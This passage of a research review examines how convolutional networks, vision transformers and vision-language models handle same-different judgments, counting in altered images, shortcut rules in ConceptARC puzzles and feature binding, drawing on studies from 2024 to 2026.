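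The networks learned most of the training styles well, although ResNet-50 still had trouble with lines. GAMR did best overall on the held-out sets but was much less accurate on them than on the training styles. The CLIP transformer did somewhat better than before on match-to-sample, but Puebla and Bowers describe its transfer as poor in every task.

Learning that a mirrored line counts as different evidently didn't teach the transformer to compare other shapes strictly. A network can fit all the training images by comparing lines and arrows closely and unrelated polygons loosely. Training also left little time for a better rule to develop, because it stopped at 99% accuracy, which the transformer reached after its first pass through the images. This mixture of styles was not enough, but a mixture with near copies in every style might still work.

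Variety within a style may matter as well. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained the ImageNet transformer on squiggles, it needed at least 25,600 images, made from at least 1,024 different objects, to reach high accuracy on out-of-distribution images.

### Meta-learning

*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, by Gupta, Rane and colleagues, reports much better transfer from a change in the training procedure. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights *φ* that makes the total loss over all drawing styles *t* as small as possible:

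∑ₜ *L*ₜ(*φ*)

Meta-learning instead looks for starting weights *θ* from which a network can quickly adapt to each style. The researchers used a method called MAML, which repeats four steps:

1. Choose one drawing style and a few labelled images in that style, called the support set.
2. Copy the network and adjust the copy to reduce its loss on the support set. The new weights are *φ*ₜ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*ₜ(*θ*), where *α* is the size of the adjustment.
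3. Measure the copy's loss on other images in the same style, called the query set.
4. Change the original starting weights *θ* so that the loss in step 3 would have been lower.

For a small adjustment, the loss in step 3 is approximately

*L*_query(*θ*) − *α* ∇*L*_query(*θ*) · ∇*L*_support(*θ*)

The second term lowers the loss when the support and query images would change the weights in similar ways. Memorising the support images therefore helps only if it also improves the answers on the query images. But a cue that works in only one style could still help, because the support and query images always share a style.

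Gupta and colleagues used small networks with two, four or six convolutional layers and no pretraining. The images came from SVRT problem 1 and nine redrawn sets. Each of the ten styles had 1,000 episodes, with four, six, eight or ten support images and three query images per episode. They gave exactly the same images to networks with ordinary training.

With ordinary training, all three networks stayed close to 50% accuracy (chance) on most styles, even those they had trained on. Only the two-layer network did much better on any style, reaching 99% on scrambled polygons and 80% on lines. With meta-learning, the two-layer network was still at chance on most styles, but the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten.

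The researchers then left one style out of training at a time and tested the six-layer network on that style. Accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten styles. It was lower for lines, arrows and scrambled polygons, and lowest for lines, though still above chance.

This is strong evidence that the training procedure affects whether a small network learns same-different at all. It is less clear evidence about how well the learned rule generalises, because the ordinary networks had mostly failed to learn the task and had no rule to transfer. The meta-learning networks also seem to have had extra help, because each episode begins with labelled support images. If the final test used the same format, the network could adapt to between four and ten labelled images of the new style before it answered. Puebla and Bowers's networks had no labelled examples of the styles they were tested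 on.

A few labelled images are unlikely to teach a network to compare shapes from scratch, so the starting weights must already have provided most of that ability. But a few images could easily correct a badly placed threshold, which accounts for many of the errors that other networks make on new drawings. Reporting accuracy before and after the adjustment would separate the two effects.

Many of the left-out styles also closely resembled styles used in training, since five of the ten are versions of the same irregular polygons. Accuracy was lower on the three styles whose non-matching shapes are nearly identical, so the six-layer network may also have learned too coarse a comparison. The ten sets did not include rectangles or connected squares, which would have tested this further.

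### How a vision transformer compares objects

Accuracy on new images can rule out some shortcuts, but different calculations can still produce the same score. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) examines how transformers compute their answers internally. Each image contained two objects, with 16 possible shapes and 16 possible colours, and the objects counted as the same only if both shape and colour matched. Transformers pretrained with CLIP or with DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, reached at least 97% accuracy after fine-tuning.

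Attention heads in a transformer pass information between image patches. In the early layers of the CLIP transformer, they mostly connected patches of the same object. From about the sixth of its 12 layers, they mostly connected an object with patches outside it, and links between the two objects were strongest around this point. Lepori and colleagues call these stages perceptual and relational. A transformer trained from random weights did not have these two distinct stages.

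Attention alone doesn't show what information a network uses, so the researchers also changed its internal calculation. They found the part of the network's internal description that encoded colour. When two objects had the same shape but different colours, they replaced this part for one object with the corresponding part from another image, so that the colours matched. The network then changed its answer from "different" to "same". Changing shape in the same way also changed the answer. The replacements worked in the early layers but not from the fifth layer on, by which point the network had apparently started comparing the objects.

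These interventions are better evidence than an attention map because they change the network's answer in a predicted direction. They make it unlikely that the network relied on colour alone or on the overall repetition of pixels. Each object fitted exactly into one patch or a block of four. In an exploratory experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues, aligning objects with patches did not help ImageNet transformers, so it may not have made the comparison unusually easy here.

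The comparison wasn't fully general. When Lepori and colleagues replaced the colour or shape codes of both objects with new ones, the network compared them well if each new code was the sum of two familiar ones, and less well if each was a blend of two. It had little success with codes sampled from the usual range of values and none with completely random codes. The network therefore hadn't just memorised particular objects, but it could compare only codes that resembled those it normally produced. This may be another reason comparisons fail when an unfamiliar drawing style produces unfamiliar codes.

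The researchers also produced a better comparison by encouraging these stages in training. A transformer without pretraining scored 76.5% on the two-object task. Its accuracy rose to 94.6% when they added a loss that made it encode shape and colour separately, and to 93.9% with a loss that encouraged it to process each object before comparing them. On a task with two pairs of objects, it scored 50.1% without the added losses and 94.1% with both. However, even with both losses, it scored only 77.4% on that task when the objects had new combinations of shape and colour.

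### Four objects and the one-pair rule

Tartaglini and colleagues, Kellman and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues all used two objects in their tests, so even perfect accuracy on every drawing style wouldn't show whether a network would apply the one-pair rule to four objects.

Lepori and colleagues' four-object task is more informative. It follows the same rule as second-order same-different, and the table shows how two simpler rules would perform on it.

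| First pair | Second pair | Correct answer | "Same" if any pair matches | "Different" if any pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | same | same | different |
| match | no match | different | same | different |
| no match | match | different | same | different |
| no match | no match | same | different | same |

If the four cases are equally common, the one-pair rule scores 25% and its reverse 75%. The CLIP and DINOv2 transformers scored at least 97%, so they must have distinguished one matching pair from two. The researchers also found a direction in the CLIP transformer's internal activity that represented "same" for a single pair and another that represented "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair's representation in the fifth layer made the network treat that pair as non-matching, whichever objects it contained. Adding the direction for the pair's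 actual relation had little effect.

Convolutional networks can learn this distinction too, since ResNet-50 mastered second-order same-different on familiar drawings. If ResNet-50 does use the one-pair rule on problem 5, that is probably because checking one pair is enough to classify the training images correctly, since it can learn to check a second pair when the labels depend on it.

Success on this task doesn't show what the same networks would do after training on problem 5, or how a CLIP transformer trained on two squiggles would classify four. None of these studies trained a network on problem 5 and then tested it on AABC images. A CLIP transformer would be particularly useful to test because it compares unrelated shapes well in several drawing styles, so false matches would be less likely to obscure the rule it had learned.

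## Do current vision-language models take similar shortcuts when they compare and count?

Researchers had to train the CLIP transformers on same-different images before testing them. A vision-language model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, can attempt the task without this training because it receives a question in words along with the image. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. An image network, often a vision transformer, converts the image into tokens, which are lists of numbers. A language model already trained on text processes these tokens together with the question and writes an answer.

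A ResNet-50 has to infer the rule from class labels, whereas the question given to a vision-language model states what to compare or count. If the model does something else, the cause is probably its earlier training on other images or text, so findings about ResNet-50 may not apply to it. Its wrong answers can also be more informative than those of a two-class classifier, which can only choose the other class. For example, an answer of "four" for the number of legs on a five-legged dog suggests that the number came from what the model had learned about dogs.

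### Counting from memory

An ordinary photograph of a dog is a poor test of counting, because a model that recognises the dog can answer "four legs" without counting. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) therefore altered familiar images, for example by adding a leg to each of 91 animals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all of which had answered every question about the unaltered images correctly.

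On the altered animals, the models gave the right number of legs only 2% of the time. Across all seven kinds of image, 76% of their answers were the usual ones. Their average accuracy was 17%, but that includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which they scored 51%, close to chance. On the six counting tasks alone, they averaged 11%.

Two later tests used other images and newer models. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) includes counting questions about edited images. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images. Each pair has a normal image and a version with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models they tested chose from four possible answers. The table gives percentages.

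| Test | Who answered | Correct on normal images | Correct on altered images | Usual number given for altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | five models from 2025 | 100 | 17 | 76 |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5 | 93 | 15 | 85 |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 | 20 | 74 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | average of 16 models | 92 | 50 | 39 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 48 | – |
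| Alzahrani and colleagues | people | 99 | 98 | – |

The 16 models included GPT-5.6 Luna and several whose weights anyone can download. One downloadable model, Gemma-4-31B, scored higher on the altered images (65%) than either commercial model. Newer models may have improved, but the rise from 17% to 50% doesn't measure by how much, because the images differ and guessing among four answers is right 25% of the time.

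Alzahrani and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning for their main test. Switching it on for four of the downloadable models raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average. They didn't repeat this with the commercial models, and the strongest models might do better.

### Did the models recall the number or miscount?

A model may answer "four" for a five-legged dog because it recalls the usual number or because it overlooks a leg. Comparing images with added and removed parts helps to separate these explanations. Overlooking parts makes a count too low, so it could produce the usual number when a dog has an extra leg but not when it is missing one. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with models giving the usual number for 64–67% of images with parts removed and 22–36% of images with parts added.

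The average scores also fit a mixture of recall and counting. Suppose that models recall the usual number for a share *r* of the images and count the rest with accuracy *c*. Recall is right on normal images and wrong on altered ones, so

accuracy on normal images = *r* + (1 − *r*)*c*

accuracy on altered images = (1 − *r*)*c*

The difference between the two is *r*. For the 16 models it is 42 percentage points, close to the 39% of altered images for which they gave the usual number. On this account, they counted correctly about 85% of the time when they didn't rely on recall.

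The kind of animal predicts the number of legs very well in ordinary photographs, but it is an irrelevant cue here because the question is about the legs in this image. Irrelevant cues can also come from the image itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. When models miscounted the marks in that cell, 56% of their answers were the number that would have fit the pattern.

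Poor perception accounts for some of the errors. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, the share of usual answers fell by 41 percentage points but accuracy rose by only 21. Other wrong answers increased from 7% to 27%, so models that stopped giving the usual number often still got the count wrong.

Vo and colleagues argue that the models' image encoder detects the extra leg, because a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output counted legs with 95% accuracy. However, an image generator had added the legs and may have left other traces that the classifier could use, so this accuracy may not show that the encoder perceives the legs themselves. Testing the classifier on normal and altered images that had both passed through the same editing step would help rule this out.

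Alzahrani and colleagues instead changed the models' internal calculation, strengthening attention to the parts the models had to count without adding any information to the image. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 downloadable models. The models had therefore underused some of the visual evidence, but such a small gain leaves most of the errors unexplained. The gain is also an upper estimate, because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

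### Counting shapes that have no usual number

A model can't rely on memory to count the dots in a random pattern. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) lists counting among the tasks on which earlier studies had found vision-language models near chance, but this is no longer true for simple images. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the dots exactly in 96% of images. On FSC-147, a collection of photographs crowded with similar objects, its count was exact in 51%, with an average error of about three objects. Errors this small suggest limited precision more than a shortcut.

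In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5% of scenes, but counted the shapes of a single class correctly in only 72.0%. When it saw one shape cut out of the scene, it judged correctly 95.9% of the time whether the shape belonged to that class. The study concludes that most counting errors don't come from missing or misreading individual shapes.

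That doesn't follow, because small errors add up, as they do when a network compares many pairs. If the model misjudged each shape 4.1% of the time, independently of the others, it would judge every shape correctly in about 72% of scenes with eight shapes but only 35% of scenes with 25. Some scenes had more than 40. The true effect could be smaller, because misreadings may cluster in a few scenes or cancel each other out. The three percentages alone are therefore compatible with ordinary perceptual errors and are no evidence that the model used a shortcut.

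### Comparing shapes without names

In 2025, vision-language models still had trouble comparing images. Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and o4-mini on tasks that combine evidence from distant parts of an image, including comparing two pictures. The models barely did better than guessing on two variants that people find trivial. Newer models have improved on other visual tests. In three groups of tasks from *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35%, 60% and 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, 82% and 84%. The 2025 result may therefore no longer hold, but these scores don't show how the newer models would do on Berman and Deng's tasks.

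One possible shortcut is to compare the names of shapes instead of their outlines. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested this with common shapes, such as squares and stars, and with random, nameless squiggles. Qwen3VL-2B matched squiggles correctly only 29% of the time. A probe of its internal representations was right 74% of the time, so they contained more detail than the model used in its answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a larger version, Qwen3VL-8B, 19 points worse on squiggles, perhaps because its verbal descriptions were misleading.

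In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), one model described each shape separately in words, and a second model chose the matching shape from the descriptions alone. This was about as accurate as showing a model the image. The two methods may still make different mistakes, but the result is further evidence for the idea that models use little more about a shape than they can put into words.

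A name is a partial cue because it captures only some of a shape's outline, though that is enough to tell a star from a square. The probe also made errors on squiggles, which suggests that perception was a problem too. These results come largely from small or older models, so they may not apply to the strongest current ones.

### A perfect score with another cue available

The best models do very well on a recent test of relations between objects. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) showed models two example scenes with the same made-up name. For example, the objects in both might follow the pattern small, large, small. The model then had to choose which of two new scenes the name also applied to. One had the same pattern with new objects, and the other reused objects from the examples in a different pattern.

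GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching pattern every time. GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 43%, but with step-by-step reasoning they reached 83% and 100%. The test measures which kind of similarity a model prefers. The made-up name could refer to either, so choosing the familiar objects isn't strictly a mistake.

However, shape provides another cue. By the researchers' definitions, all the objects within an example have the same shape, as do all the objects in the scene with the matching pattern, while the other scene mixes shapes. A model could therefore choose the "right" scene by checking that all its shapes are the same, without comparing sizes or colours, even though the intended pattern concerns only size and colour.

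Smaller models probably don't rely on this cue alone. When Minegishi and colleagues randomly varied sizes and colours, which leaves the kinds of shape unchanged, Gemma-4-E4B's rate of pattern choices fell from about 75% to 50%. The larger Gemma-4-26B's rate fell only from about 100% to 92%, perhaps because it perceives the patterns more reliably or because it uses the shape cue. Making all the objects in the other scene the same shape would remove the cue.

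None of these studies tested whether a vision-language model would apply the one-pair rule.

### Correct answers with unintended rules

Language models can also state the rule they have found, which a ResNet-50 can't do. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used this ability to look for shortcuts. They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "same and different" or "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

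The models received each puzzle either as an image or as text that used a number for each colour. They answered with a rule and a finished grid. The researchers then judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. The colour numbers are an irrelevant cue, because they exist only in the text version and the designers assigned them arbitrarily. In another puzzle, Claude identified the lowest shape in a stack as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. This worked on the examples, but that share has nothing to do with which shape is underneath.

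When given the puzzles as text, o3 solved 76% of them, compared with 73% for people, who saw images. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's, or 9% excluding the human rules that the researchers couldn't classify. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people never saw the colour numbers and so couldn't have used them.

With images, poor perception was the larger problem. The accuracy of o3 fell to 29%, although it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. On the same-different puzzles, it scored 83% with text and 27% with images. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

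Newer models still do poorly on the same concepts. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles and tested downloadable models on them as text. The best scores were 44% on "same and different" and 33% on counting. The best model overall, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93% of puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

A partial rule would produce this pattern because it works on some grids and fails on others. Occasional slips would also produce it, and Mondorf and colleagues didn't ask the models to state their rules. The puzzles were presented as text, so poor image perception can't be the cause.

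### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid that came with it. With text, it did in 92–98% of cases. The check excludes rules unrelated to the answer, but it can't show which rule produced a correct grid when the intended rule and an unintended one give the same grid.

Wrong answers are more useful, because an unintended rule that really guided the model should fail on some of the new grids. The next table, calculated from the study's percentages, shows how often the models' text answers were correct, depending on the rule they stated, with the number of puzzles in brackets.

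| Model | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% (275) | 55% (137) | 35% (65) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% (221) | 54% (105) | 16% (147) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% (276) | 36% (70) | 24% (102) |

All three models were much less accurate when they stated an unintended rule, even though that rule fitted all the examples. The stated rules must therefore be related to how the models reached their answers. But this is only a correlation, and a hard puzzle could make a model more likely both to state an unintended rule and to get the grid wrong.

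Asking a model to state its rule may change the method it uses. The required format puts the rule before the grid, and a language model writes its answer in order, so the grid can depend on the rule it has just written. Minegishi and colleagues found that a model can have more than one method. They disabled the three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B that contributed most to choosing the matching pattern. Its direct answers fell to chance, but with step-by-step reasoning it again chose the matching pattern every time. A rule stated after such reasoning might not describe what the model does when it answers immediately.

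The rules that models state also vary between attempts. Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times. Among the puzzles that each model answered in all three runs, its rule fell into the same category every time for only 54–56%. A stated rule is thus useful evidence about a single answer, especially when it predicts an unusual mistake, but weaker evidence about a model's general method.

### Linking features to the right object

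To compare objects, a model also has to track which colour belongs with which shape, a task researchers call binding. Buzeta and colleagues found that a small transformer took a shortcut when doing this with text. The model read a list such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by an item for each shape, such as "the circle is item A". It then had to say which item went with red.

After training on lists of up to eight objects, the model was perfect on new lists of that length but scored 37% on longer ones. The researchers swapped parts of its internal activity between two inputs to see which information determined its answer. The answer depended mostly on an object's position in the list, not its colour or shape. Position is an irrelevant cue because reordering the list would not change the correct answer.

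The researchers then trained the model on images of the objects, followed by a mixture of text and images. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 70%, and it now linked objects mainly by their features. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that images discouraged the shortcut because an object's place in a picture did not affect the answer. The model had originally failed partly because it had never seen positions beyond the eighth. When the researchers spread the text lists over more positions, accuracy rose to 58% without images.

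They found a similar but smaller shift in three generations of Qwen, whose vision-language versions relied more on features and less on position than the text-only versions did. This finding is about how models find information in text, so it isn't evidence that vision-language models compare pictures by position. Better binding in text also doesn't guarantee that a model can compare outlines. The Qwen3-VL family showed the largest shift towards features, but its smallest version still did poorly at matching squiggles.
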